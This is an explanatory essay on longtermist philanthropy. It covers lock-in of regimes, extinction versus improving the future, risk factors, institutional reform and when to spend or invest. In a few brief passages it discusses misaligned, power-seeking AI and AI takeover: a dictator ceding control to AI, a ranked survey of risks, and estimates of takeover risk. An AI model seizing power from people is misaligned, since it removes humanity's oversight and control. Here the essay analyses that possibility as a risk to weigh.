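One way a regime could become permanent is through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A government could give AGI systems a constitution to enforce. Unlike human officials, who die or change their minds, these systems can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and check later versions against the original. AI might also make rulers effectively immortal, and Hutchinson notes that a dictator's natural death has often ended a dictatorship.

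The other is through space settlement. If a group that holds a star system can defend it against a much stronger attacker, the first division of star systems could last indefinitely. Forethought finds this plausible because attackers would have to aim across light years, while defenders could make protective dust clouds or threaten to destroy the resources the attackers want.

Even a short-lived change can have permanent effects if it lasts until one of these events. In Forethought's example, a dictator secures power for ten years and uses that time to secure twenty more. If AGI arrives within those twenty years, the dictator can use it to make the regime permanent. A donor who prevented the original seizure of power would have changed the whole future, even though the regime would have looked temporary at first.

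Both mechanisms are open to doubt. New technology has often upset the balance of power, and Hutchinson expects AI to bring unusually rapid technological change. Faster spacecraft might also overtake the first settlers. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction this century is at least as likely as lock-in. But Hutchinson doubts that we can trust intuitions about lasting change here, since the world after superintelligent AI may be unrecognisable.

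A donor who helps to bring about a permanent state doesn't necessarily have a permanent effect. Vasco Grilo, a commenter on Hutchinson's post, estimates that even if the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens lasts forever, it brings the move away from cages forward by only about three to ten years. Similarly, a donor who helps to pass a treaty on control of AI may only bring it forward by five years. The effect could still be permanent if someone would otherwise have locked in a dictatorship during those five years.

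### When survival is only a delay

Another commenter, Ben Millwood, objected that preventing extinction, too, has a lasting effect only if later risk is low. Otherwise humanity survives this decade and dies out in a later century. Hutchinson's case for focusing on extinction therefore depends on the time of perils hypothesis, as do the largest estimates of the value of existential risk work.

People who believe this hypothesis often point to space settlement, which could spread humanity so widely that no single disaster would reach everyone. Millwood replies that the same distances might also protect ideas and social structures. Anyone who expects space settlement to make survival permanent needs a further reason to think it won't make anything else permanent. He accepts that someone could reasonably have one.

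High later risk isn't in itself a reason to prioritise work on dictatorship over work on extinction, because a human dictatorship can't outlast humanity. In the next table, v is again the value of one century. The example is invented and assumes that a dictatorship would halve the value of every century it lasts.

| What the donor prevents | Gain if later risk is 20% per century | Gain if later risk is 0.01% per century |
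|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5v | 10,000v |
| A dictatorship that lasts as long as humanity | 2.5v | 5,000v |
| A dictatorship that lasts at most two centuries | 0.9v | 1v |

If the dictatorship would last as long as humanity, preventing extinction is worth twice as much as preventing the dictatorship, whether later risk is high or low. If the dictatorship would fall after two centuries, preventing extinction is worth between five and six times as much when later risk is high, and 10,000 times as much when it is low. Hutchinson's argument is therefore strongest when later risk is low and dictatorships are temporary. The donor's choice also depends on how likely each catastrophe is and how easy it is to prevent.

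The dangers may also be connected. A commenter called Bella suggested that a dictator might hand more control to AI in order to stay in power, which could make an AI takeover easier. In that case, preventing the dictatorship would also lower the risk of extinction.

### How bad extinction is

Every lost century counts as a loss in the table, but not on some moral views. Michael St Jules, a researcher who took part in Tremlett's discussion, sees no benefit in creating people for their own sake. On his view, extinction harms the billions of people who would die in it, while a bad future could harm vastly more. He would therefore prioritise how well future beings live if humanity survives.

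Other people reach the same ranking because they fear that the future will contain more suffering than happiness. In *Discussion Thread*, Charlie Harrison warned that the future could be very bad if people treat digital minds as they now treat livestock. Extinction would then be better than survival. A donor who takes this possibility seriously has a reason to reduce the chance of terrible futures before trying to make survival more likely.

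Mogensen used four outcomes to argue against the idea that creating happy people is neutral. Each number is a person's wellbeing, and a dash means the person never exists.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Outcome D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Person 2 | −2 | – | 2 | −2 |
| Person 3 | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Person 4 | – | 2 | – | – |

1. B and C have the same number of people at the same levels of wellbeing, so they are equally good.
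2. C and D contain the same people. Both totals are 9, so anyone who judges a fixed population by its total wellbeing must consider D as good as C. Mogensen calls D better, but the argument works if they are equal.
3. D is therefore at least as good as B. If B were better than A, D would be better than A too.
4. D differs from A only by one extra happy person. If creating happy people is neutral, D is not better than A, so B can't be better than A either.

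But B avoids a life not worth living and adds two good ones, so Mogensen finds it absurd to deny that B is better. St Jules called the example "pretty compelling" against a single ranking of outcomes. He doesn't think ethics needs one, because he is more concerned with what is better from each individual's perspective. The argument therefore gives a donor who shares his view some reason to reconsider it, but she need not put extinction first.

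### The summit survey

As some evidence for the shift that Hutchinson described, MacAskill reported a survey he ran at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. He asked people to rank nine areas by where they would assign a highly capable person who could work productively in any of them. He combined their answers using Borda scores, which give an area more points the higher each person ranks it.

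| Rank | Area |
|---|---|
| 1 | AI-enabled concentration of human power |
| 2 | Misaligned, power-seeking AI |
| 3 (tie) | AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making |
| 3 (tie) | Governance after AGI |
| 5 | Biological risks |
| 6 | The character of AI systems |
| 7 | AI wellbeing and rights |
| 8 | Acausal trade (cooperation between agents that cannot affect each other) |
| 9 | Space governance |

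Only 16 people responded, and MacAskill warned that there was probably selection bias. A single survey also can't show that opinions have changed. The respondents were deciding where one more person should work, so they may have put concentrated power first because few people work on it, rather than because they considered it the greatest danger.

### The Existential Choices Debate Week

The vote in the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) merged several of these questions. From 17 to 23 March, users voted on whether extra work does more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" or by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". Those who agreed with the debate statement favoured work on extinction. The organisers' footnotes defined "our" as all intelligent life that began on Earth, and limited the second option to means other than reducing extinction risk.

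Under these definitions, only the pandemic in the first table clearly counts as extinction. AI takeover and permanent dictatorship fall on the other side, along with every project to improve futures that are already good. A donor who wants to prevent a dictatorship would vote the same way as one who expects a good future and wants legal rights for digital minds. Someone who follows Bostrom's Maxipok rule, and so wants to prevent every existential catastrophe, has priorities on both sides of the vote.

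Comments in *Discussion Thread* show that this affected how people voted. Jelle Donders leaned towards disagreeing, but would have leaned towards agreeing if the statement had covered existential risks and futures where we "thrive". William Kiely agreed fairly strongly, but only by ignoring the definition of "our", because under that definition an AI takeover that kills all humans counts as survival.

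People using the same definition gave very different estimates of the risk. In the discussion Tremlett hosted, Moorhouse put it at much less than 1%, while Greg Colbourn, who advocates a moratorium on AI development, put it at about 90% this century without one. Moorhouse counted surviving AI as intelligent life, whereas Colbourn doubted that it would count as life or matter morally. Colbourn also thought an AI takeover far more likely than most people do.

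Tremlett considered redefining extinction to include a takeover by AI without consciousness or moral value. Cotton-Barratt objected that people with different moral views might then never agree on what counts as extinction. He preferred MacAskill's proposed division into four aims: ensuring that there is a future, making human-controlled futures more likely, making those futures better, and making AI-controlled futures better. Cotton-Barratt suggested comparing the first two with the other two.

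His version would group preventing AI takeover with biodefence, which is closer to how Kiely read the statement. But it would still group preventing a human dictatorship with improving a good society, since both make human-controlled futures better. The donor can separate these aims by asking how much to spend on preventing extinction, on preventing other permanent catastrophes, and on improving futures that avoid both.

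Voters also gave different kinds of reasons. The commenter Buck thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Angelina Li was very unsure and voted slightly against the statement because some projects to improve the future seemed so neglected. *Best of*, the organisers' summary of the week, shows the final vote as an image but gives no totals. Even exact totals would not show how many people wanted to prevent dystopia and how many wanted to make good futures better.

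A forum user, jackva, questioned whether the debate was useful, because few projects predictably affect only one side. A participant quoted on the EA Forum page for the week likewise thought that work serving both purposes offered more leverage than work that only makes the future better. This overlap is a good reason for a donor to skip the question when choosing between an AI pause and protection for whistleblowers, but it doesn't help her choose between air filters against a pandemic and limits on a government's control of AI, because those prevent different catastrophes.

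## Particular risks or the conditions that raise and lower them

A donor who pays for air filters is working against one kind of catastrophe. She could instead try to change a risk factor, a condition that makes several kinds more likely. Ord's main example is great-power war. If the great powers were close to war, they might rush out unsafe AI systems, develop new biological weapons and stop sharing information about outbreaks. Ord suggests that better education may be a security factor, a condition that lowers existential risk.

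### Measuring a factor

In *The precipice*, Ord measures a risk factor by how much lower total existential risk this century would be without it. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview about the book, he guesses that total risk would fall by about a tenth if we could be certain that the great powers would not fight each other this century. He puts the total at one in six, so great-power war contributes about 1/60, or about 1.7 percentage points.

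Risks and risk factors are measured in the same unit, so a donor can compare them directly. Ord puts the risk from asteroids far below 1%. Yet he noticed that people who care about existential risk tend to see an asteroid researcher as part of their group, and someone easing tension between China and the United States as an outsider.

The contributions of several risk factors can't be added together, because they overlap. In an invented example, there is a 1% chance that an AI arms race causes a catastrophe, which can happen only if rival powers distrust each other and no treaty restrains them. Removing the distrust would eliminate the whole 1% risk, and so would a treaty. Each factor therefore contributes one percentage point, but removing both lowers the risk by only one point in total.

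The estimates are also rough. Ord puts the direct existential risk from climate change at about one in a thousand, and its contribution as a risk factor at between 0.1% and 1%, mainly because it uses up governments' capacity to deal with other problems. Later in the interview he suggests that this strain might raise the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth. On his figures for those two risks, that would add about 1.2 percentage points, which is above his range.

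He is more sceptical of "double catastrophes", in which two separate disasters together do what neither could do alone. If each has a one in a hundred chance and they are unrelated, the chance of both is only one in ten thousand. A factor that slightly raises an already large risk matters more.

### Targeted and broad work

A factor's contribution is what the world would gain if someone removed the factor entirely. No donor can do that, so she needs to know what her own money would change. In *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead (2013) asks whether it is better to prepare for specific challenges or to improve humanity's general ability to deal with many possible ones. Targeted work includes pathogen screening, such as testing patients with unexplained illnesses for new diseases, while broad work includes helping international institutions make better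 decisions.

A "broad" intervention can be one that could have its effect by many paths, or one with many steps along each path, a distinction made in the EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*. Promoting peace has many of both, while a scholarship for a student who might one day design better pathogen tests has many steps but only one path. Work on a risk factor can also be quite narrow. A hotline between two nuclear powers, for example, reduces the chance of war in one specific way.

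Several writers defend broad work by pointing to history. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads about something like a telephone in a novel and wants future people to have good long-distance communication. This person could not have designed a telephone, but could have helped by teaching or by defending science against its opponents. The essayist Gwern Branwen imagines someone in England in the same year who spends a lifetime studying the Devil and the Apocalypse to prevent the end of humanity, but who would have done more good by contributing to economic growth or science.

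Ord replies that the comparison with earlier centuries may mislead. Most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed since the mid-twentieth century, so we can name the dangers and work on them directly. He adds that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work.

A simple model illustrates how much this difference in funding could matter. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) consider the possibility that each doubling of spending on a problem achieves about the same amount. An extra dollar is then worth k/x, where x is current spending and k reflects how much each doubling achieves. If broad work has 10,000 times as much money, k must also be 10,000 times as large for an extra dollar to do as much good there. They call the case for this model far from conclusive. An average over all broad work also hides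 neglected areas, and they name long-term forecasting and health systems in poorer countries as examples.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented, and they are much larger than a $10 million grant could achieve. This century, engineered pandemics pose an existential risk of 5%, AI 3% and nuclear war 2%. For the same price, the donor can fund either of two programmes:

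- Broad work on international institutions cuts each risk by a twentieth. It removes 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.5 percentage points.
- Targeted work on pathogen screening cuts the largest risk by 8%. It removes 5% × 0.08 = 0.4 percentage points.

The broad programme reduces total risk more, although it reduces the largest risk less. But cutting every risk by a twentieth would be difficult. Ord thinks that ruling out great-power war would remove a tenth of total risk, so the programme would need to have half that effect.

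Adding the reductions also overstates the benefit, because humanity gains nothing if screening stops a pandemic in a century when nuclear war would have destroyed civilisation anyway. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving all three is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or 90.3%. The broad programme raises this chance by 0.47 percentage points and the targeted one by 0.38, so the broad programme still ranks first.

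This kind of overlap matters more when the risks are large. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give an example with a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (0.09 × 0.40) rather than 3.2% (0.04 × 0.80).

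In one study's first experiment, 783 people divided an imaginary $100 million among three existential risks. On average they spread the money more evenly than was best, and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The task included no broad programmes, but a donor who likes broad work because it covers everything should still check whether she is just spreading her money out of habit.

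Double counting inflates the estimated benefit of the broad programme but not that of screening. EA Forum's *compound existential risk* describes how climate change could increase international tension and so set off an AI race. A list of risks might count the resulting catastrophe under both climate change and AI. In the donor's example, the 2% for nuclear war might include wars in which one side also releases an engineered pathogen, and she may already have counted these in the 5% for pandemics. If one percentage point is counted twice, the real total is 9% and the broad programme removes 0.45 points. If both points are counted twice, it removes 0.4 points, the same as screening.

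Weak evidence about cause and effect can reverse the ranking. The donor might be 90% confident that screening works as described, because she can follow each step from a test to a contained outbreak. If she is only 60% confident in the institutional programme, the expected reductions are 0.36 points for screening and 0.30 points for the programme.

| Assumption | Broad work | Targeted work |
|---|---|---|
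| Reductions simply added | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Independent risks that overlap | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| One percentage point counted twice | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Two percentage points counted twice | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 60% confidence in broad work, 90% in targeted | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Each row after the first changes only one assumption. With the original reductions and 90% confidence in screening, she needs at least 72% confidence in the broad programme to prefer it. She also has to consider whether the programme could do harm. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, warns in its *Longtermist institutional reform report* that concern for future generations could become the cause of one political party, which would make progress much harder.

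War shows how hard it can be to find good grants for reducing a large risk factor. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance that war will directly cause an existential catastrophe in the next century, but also says that thousands of people already work on the problem and that reducing it seems very difficult. It recommends combining expertise in international conflict with expertise in another top problem, such as AI, which is a more targeted way to work on a risk factor.

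Ord worries that people who think only about separate risks may overlook something as important as great-power war. But he also calls the idea of risk factors "dangerous", because people who accept it may go back to generic work that everyone already values and stop looking for neglected problems where they could achieve more.

### How many kinds of work longtermism supports

Greaves and Tarsney ask whether the usual argument for longtermism justifies a wide range of work. The argument relies on a few examples of reducing risks from technology. It supports what they call minimal longtermism, the view that philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should direct significantly more resources to reducing those risks. Expansive longtermism is a much stronger view, which includes the claim that there are many very different ways to greatly improve the far future. They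 think it may be true, but find the arguments for it more speculative.

Minimal longtermism still allows indirect work. Better education could produce more capable scientists and officials, and voters who demand better policies on pandemics and nuclear weapons. Better forecasting could give earlier warning of dangerous technology. Greaves and Tarsney also find it convincing that raising the world's health systems to international minimum standards would save more lives per dollar than bed nets, even if the only benefit counted is the lower risk of extinction. This is the $250 billion programme that looks worse than global health after Thorstad's corrections, so a donor who expects high later risk has reason to disagree with them.

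They can't say whether faster economic growth raises or lowers existential risk. It might shorten a dangerous period, but it might also bring advanced AI sooner, before the governments and companies that control it have developed better values.

Many indirect projects greatly benefit people alive today, which makes them attractive but also means that governments and other donors already fund them. Greaves and Tarsney suspect that in some heavily funded areas, an extra dollar does less good than a dollar spent on bed nets, even after counting its effect on existential risk.

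They conclude that most work with a fairly strong longtermist case reduces existential risk from technology, directly or indirectly. The two likely exceptions they name are investing money for later and settling space. They are very uncertain about trying to permanently improve moral values or political institutions. People have tried to influence both for thousands of years, in many competing directions, and there is no clear reason to expect an improvement to last the way extinction would.

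The best choice may also change as spending grows. In one scenario that Greaves and Tarsney describe, society soon runs out of good targeted projects. The most effective ways to reduce risk are then those that also help people now, such as good government and a well-educated public. A donor could accept this and still fund pathogen screening today, because some of the best targeted work is still unfunded.

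### When the work is done and when the risk falls

Work done now can lower risk soon or only much later. A new screening laboratory might stop a pandemic next year, while a constitution adopted next year might prevent a war in 2300. Deciding whether to work now doesn't settle which of these a donor should prefer.

This choice is also separate from the one between targeted and broad work. A commenter on *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?* points out that very fast institutional reform could reduce risk soon, while building up academic research on AI safety might reduce it only much later.

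The essay's writer, Michael Dickens, argues that lasting institutions might do more good than most current work on existential risk, because they could lower risk in every later century. The argument has three assumptions:

1. The long-term probability of existential catastrophe matters more than the short-term probability.
2. Most current efforts reduce risk only for a short time.
3. Reforming institutions to protect future generations has a better chance of reducing risk permanently.

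For the second assumption, Dickens gives the example of nuclear disarmament treaties, which tend to break down over time. AI safety might be an exception if a friendly AI went on to reduce every other risk. He is about 60% confident that most efforts are temporary, and says this estimate rests more on intuition than evidence.

Dickens gives a 3 in 4 chance that effective altruists underrate long-term risk reduction, but only a 1 in 3 chance that extra money does more good there than in short-term work. He also gives a 1 in 3 chance that institutional reform is the best way to reduce long-term risk. The first two figures are compatible. In a commenter's invented example, short-term work scores 100 and long-term work scores 80, but people treat long-term work as if it scored 50. They underrate long-term work but are still right to fund short-term work first. Dickens labels his overall confidence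 "Unlikely", so the essay is better read as a case for investigating reform than for funding it.

In the comments, Dickens says he thinks reducing this century's risk is almost certainly more cost-effective than institutional reform if the risk is one sixth this century and one sixth in all later centuries combined, as Ord's figures suggest. If the risk is 10% this century and 90% afterwards, he thinks institutional reform is probably more cost-effective, provided that it helps in all later centuries and current work helps only in this one. He doesn't think these conditions are very likely.

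The next table shows how much two projects would raise humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe in both periods. One cuts this century's risk by a tenth, and the other cuts the combined later risk by a tenth.

| Risk this century | Risk in all later centuries | Gain from cutting this century's risk | Gain from cutting later risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1/6 | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 10% | 90% | 0.1 points | 8.1 points |

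In the second row, the chance of avoiding catastrophe starts at 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. Cutting this century's risk from 10% to 9% raises that chance only to 0.91 × 0.1 = 9.1%, because a later catastrophe will probably destroy humanity anyway. Cutting later risk from 90% to 81% raises the chance to 0.9 × 0.19 = 17.1%.

The tie in the first row depends on both projects cutting their share of risk by the same proportion, but an institution would have to work for centuries to cut all later risk by a tenth. If reform removes only 1% of later risk, it gains 0.14 points in the first row, a tenth of what work on this century's risk gains. In the second row, reform still gains more, 0.8 points compared with 0.1. A donor therefore has to estimate how dangerous later centuries will be and how long her reform would keep working.

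Commenters raised two further objections. One was that later risk may be low but very hard to reduce, since halving a risk of 0.01% could be much harder than halving one of 10%. The other was that later generations can deal with their own dangers, whereas only people alive today can prevent a catastrophe this decade. Dickens replied that someone who trusts later generations has a reason to invest money for them. A commenter answered that if nobody reduces risk in the meantime, there may be nobody left to spend the money.

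### Whether institutions for future generations last

Founders Pledge gives examples of very long-lived institutions. Icelanders founded their parliament, the Althingi, in 930, and it met regularly for nearly a thousand years. The descendants of a Japanese temple builder ran his firm, Kongō Gumi, for more than 1,400 years. These cases show that an organisation can keep its purpose for centuries, but they are rare, and building temples is quite different from getting governments to consider the interests of people who can't yet vote. Founders Pledge admits that it is very hard to establish the value of broad improvements to political institutions.

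Wales offers a more direct test. According to *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, the Welsh parliament's page on its review of the law, the Act set seven goals and required public bodies to publish objectives for meeting them. It also created a Future Generations Commissioner to guard the interests of future generations.

The office of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales has lasted so far. Its *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) describes the office's work ten years after the duties took effect, as a new government prepares its own objectives. The law helps maintain attention to the subject by requiring ministers to publish a report on future trends within 12 months of every Welsh general election.

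But surviving ten years is weak evidence that an institution will last for centuries. An office with a 5% chance of being abolished each year would have a 60% chance of lasting a decade but only a 0.6% chance of lasting a century.

The evidence on whether the Act has worked is mixed. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) found that the Act had been implemented too slowly and that few members of the public knew about it. Witnesses generally thought the Commissioner was good value for money, but the committee found the value of the legislation hard to assess. The Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), which summarises the findings, says that public bodies still fail to put long-term thinking ahead of short-term budget pressures.

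The Commissioner's aims are also much wider than existential risk. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025) calls on politicians to explain how they will reverse nature loss, cut carbon emissions, reduce poverty and inequality, prevent ill health, fix the food system and protect culture. A donor could help create a similar office elsewhere that achieved all these aims but did little about engineered pandemics or AI.

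If she wants such an office to lower existential risk, she should ask for that to be one of its legal duties, and look at how the office would enforce its duties and who would fund it. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee recommended considering a power for the Commissioner to take public bodies to court, and having the parliament, not the government, appoint and fund the office. The Commissioner can already hold formal reviews of public bodies, which the committee considered effective, but an accounting rule prevents the office from saving money for them.

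## Direct work now or resources for later

Unlike the Welsh commissioner, a private donor is free to save. She could decide that existential risk is the right target for her $10 million, that engineered pandemics worry her most and that pathogen screening is the best way to prevent them, and still leave the money in shares until 2050. By then she would have more money, and researchers might know which kinds of screening work. Investing for decades or centuries to give later is called patient philanthropy.

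MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that longtermists have a strong reason to start from the option of saving money for later. Civilisation might last for billions of years, so a delay of a few centuries gives up only a tiny part of the future that the money could improve. Meanwhile, a fund that grows at 5% a year above inflation becomes about 17,000 times as large in 200 years.

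The world economy grows too, so the fund's share of it rises much more slowly than the fund itself. If the return is one percentage point higher than economic growth, the share becomes about seven times as large in 200 years. The relevant number depends on what the fund will buy. If it pays researchers, whose salaries tend to rise with the economy, its buying power will grow closer to 7 times than 17,000 times.

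### Influentialness

The comparison depends on timing as well as growth, because a dollar may do more good at one time than at another. MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as how much expected good a unit of resources does if someone spends it directly then. Direct spending excludes investing, whether in shares or in recruiting more altruists.

Influentialness depends on what people know as well as on what is happening around them. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who lived at a pivotal moment and had a chance to shape the whole human future, but who was not influential because they could not have known it. Influentialness also depends on who holds the money. A farmer in the Central African Republic may live at a crucial time but have no way to reach the best opportunities, so the donor should also ask who could use her money best.

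Better knowledge can justify waiting even if the money never grows. Suppose the right use of some money is worth 1 and the wrong use is worth nothing. If the donor has a 60% chance of choosing correctly and a later person who shares her values has an 80% chance, passing the money on raises its expected value from 0.6 to 0.8. She should be willing to lose up to 0.2 in expected value by waiting.

The later person may also face different options. In another of MacAskill's examples, the best option for the person with the money today is worth 1. The later person has a 50% chance of finding an option worth 2, and will otherwise have one worth 0.5. The average is 1.25, so the first person should wait. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, the average is 0.65 and the first person should spend the money herself.

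### Whether this is the most influential time

If people today are far more influential than anyone who comes later, the donor should spend now despite the growth she gives up. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live "during the hinge of history". MacAskill restates this as the claim that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He thinks this is quite unlikely and gives two arguments against it.

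One argument uses base rates. Someone who knows only that they live in Scotland should put their chance of being among its 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million. By the same reasoning, if a trillion trillion people are still to come, our chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the chance is one in a hundred million.

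Only very strong evidence can overcome odds like these. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Raising the probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial with a just-significant result has a Bayes factor of around 3. The evidence for the hinge of history consists of informal arguments about future technology, and he doubts that these can be millions of times stronger than such a trial.

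MacAskill adds that people are bad at judging the importance of their own time. Over two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to unify the country because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". People who want the world to take extinction seriously also have a motive to believe that the danger is greatest now. MacAskill thinks an argument that concludes we live at the most important time ever is more likely to contain a mistake than to be correct.

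His other argument extrapolates from the past. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, accepted slavery and torture, and could have done nothing about an asteroid. We would rather such a person had passed their money on to us. The case is less clear for someone in 1920 or 1970, but it supports the same conclusion, because few people in those years could have worked on risks from synthetic biology or AI, and scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s. If knowledge keeps improving, later people should be more influential than we are.

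MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual in some ways. Because humanity lives on one planet, one person can reach nearly everyone, and a given sum is a larger share of all resources than it would be if we lived on many. The economy is also growing at a rate that can't last. Even 2% growth a year for 10,000 years would produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. If a few technologies decide the future, people are most likely to invent them during a period of fast progress. He considers this the best argument that we live at the hinge of history. But it applies to the next few centuries or millennia, and the donor needs to know whether today is a better time to act than the rest of that period.

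### Mogensen's replies

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill has changed Parfit's claim. Parfit thought our time was decisive because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version assumes that an astronomical number of people will follow us, so anyone who knew that version to be true would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

The calculation changes if extinction is possible. Let N be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or will live in the future. Our chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N over all possible futures, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last. If they are, our chance of being among the top million is 1 in 7,700, so our overall chance is at least a tenth of that, or 1 in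 77,000. This is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion.

This reply removes most, but not all, of the improbability. Raising a probability of 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 10 still requires a Bayes factor of about 8,600, even though statisticians describe a factor of 100 as decisive. However, if the donor's alternative is a fund that pays out in 2050, she only has to compare today with 2050, rather than rank herself against everyone who will ever live. MacAskill considers a narrower claim, covering the next thousand years, and finds it more plausible but still unlikely.

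Mogensen objects that the argument from the past compares how much good people could do by spending directly at different times, whereas a donor has to choose between spending and investing at one time. Someone in 1600 probably had poor opportunities both to spend and to invest. If the value of investing has always risen in step with the value of spending, the rising trend gives a donor no reason to wait.

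He also doubts that MacAskill clearly distinguishes investment from direct spending. Using one's time to recruit altruists counts as investment, yet MacAskill seems to treat lasting changes in a society's values as direct spending. Defining investment as anything that aims at distant benefits would not solve the problem, because longtermists aim at distant benefits with everything they do and so could never choose direct work. The distinction is clear enough for money in a fund, but a grant to train young biosecurity researchers is harder to classify, since it increases the number of people who share the goal and may also produce useful research within a year.

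MacAskill has since changed his mind about some of the evidence. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that his AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach particular levels of ability) had shifted a great deal, and that he now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He also trusted detailed reasoning about particular technologies more than before, because people who reasoned that way had made good predictions about the coronavirus pandemic, solar power and the growth of AI, and had often made money from them.

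This weakens the base-rate argument, which depends partly on such reasoning being unreliable. It also affects the argument from the past, because a donor who expects human-level AI within five years cannot assume she has centuries to learn. MacAskill still advises large donors to wait, but now for years rather than centuries.

### A break-even rule

The donor can make her own comparison with four numbers:

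- a is the good that a unit of money does now.
- b is the good that a unit does later.
- G is the number of times the money multiplies while she waits.
- p is the probability that the money survives and someone can still use it for her goal.

She should spend now if a is greater than p × G × b. For example, if her fund would grow by 5% a year for 50 years, G is about 11.5. If she gives it a 50% chance of surviving and being usable, p is 0.5. Then p × G is about 5.7, so she should spend now if work now does more than 5.7 times as much good per unit as work in 50 years.

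The threshold rises if people will also know more by then. On MacAskill's figures, the chance of choosing correctly is 60% now and 80% later. A unit therefore does a third more good later from better knowledge alone, which raises the threshold to about 7.6.

The one-half chance is less pessimistic than it may sound, because it corresponds to only a 1.4% chance of losing the fund each year. The loss could come from theft, confiscation, managers who no longer share the donor's values, or an existential catastrophe that leaves nobody to help. The next table shows how many times larger the expected usable money becomes at 5% growth.

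| Chance of losing the fund each year | After 50 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 17,300 |
| 1.4% | 5.7 | 1,080 |
| 3% | 2.5 | 39 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

If a fund has a 5% chance of being lost each year, waiting gains nothing, no matter how long the donor waits. The fund's chance of surviving for two centuries therefore matters as much as its return, and few donors can estimate that chance well.

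Existential risk lowers p only a little if it is spread evenly over time. On Ord's estimate of one in six for the century, an even spread would give humanity about a 91% chance of surviving the next 50 years. But if most of that risk falls in the next ten years, money that arrives in 50 years will come too late to reduce it. In the rule, a is then high and b is low. A donor who believes in the time of perils has to ask whether it will still be going on when her fund pays out.

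### Diminishing returns

Under the break-even rule, she would spend everything at the better time, which is rarely sensible for a large donor because grants usually do less good as spending rises. MacAskill describes a model by the economist Philip Trammell that includes this effect. In the model, the good done at any time depends on the amount spent, how quickly returns diminish, and how influential that time is.

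Suppose, for illustration, that the good done is proportional to the square root of the amount spent, so that four times the money does twice the good. A fund that grows 11.5 times then does only about 3.4 times the good. If the fund has a 50% chance of surviving, this assumption lowers the threshold from 5.7 to about 1.7.

She also does best by dividing the money:

| Influentialness now compared with 50 years later | Best share to spend now |
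|---|---|
| Equal | 26% |
| 1.7 times as high | 50% |
| 3 times as high | 76% |
| 5.7 times as high | 92% |

When the present and the later time are equally influential, dividing the money between them does about 16% more good than investing all of it, and nearly twice as much good as spending it all today.

These figures fit someone who provides most of the money in a field. A smaller donor can treat her own returns as roughly constant, because a gift of $10 million barely changes the return on the next dollar in a field that already receives billions. Her decision about when to give depends on how much everyone else spends now and will spend later. If other donors are about to spend much more on pandemic prevention, her dollar does more good before they do.

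Trammell's model also has a yearly discount rate, which covers the chance that extinction or lock-in ends the opportunity to do good. For a fund that grows at a constant rate, and with constant influentialness, a model of this kind has a simple solution. The best share of the fund to spend each year is

s = r − (r − δ)/η,

where r is the rate of return, δ is the discount rate and η measures how quickly returns diminish. If η is 1, doubling the yearly spending halves the good that the next dollar does. With a return of 5%, the formula gives these yearly spending rates:

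| | Discount rate 1% | Discount rate 5% | Discount rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns diminish slowly (η = 0.5) | Keep waiting | 5% | 35% |
| Doubling spending halves the value of the next dollar (η = 1) | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Returns diminish quickly (η = 2) | 3% | 5% | 12.5% |

In the middle row, the best spending rate equals the discount rate, whatever the return on investments. A higher return leaves more money for later, but each later dollar then does less good, and the two effects cancel. In the top left cell, the model has no best rate because waiting another year always looks better. MacAskill thinks real donors would not wait forever, since knowledge will eventually improve more slowly and each generation of delay leaves less of the future to influence.

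Most of the variation in the table comes from the discount rate. A funder who thinks her opportunity has a 1% chance of ending each year should spend slowly, while one who puts the chance at 20% should spend a large part of her fund every year. For AI safety, this estimate depends largely on when advanced AI will arrive and whether money will still be useful afterwards.

### Models of spending on AI safety

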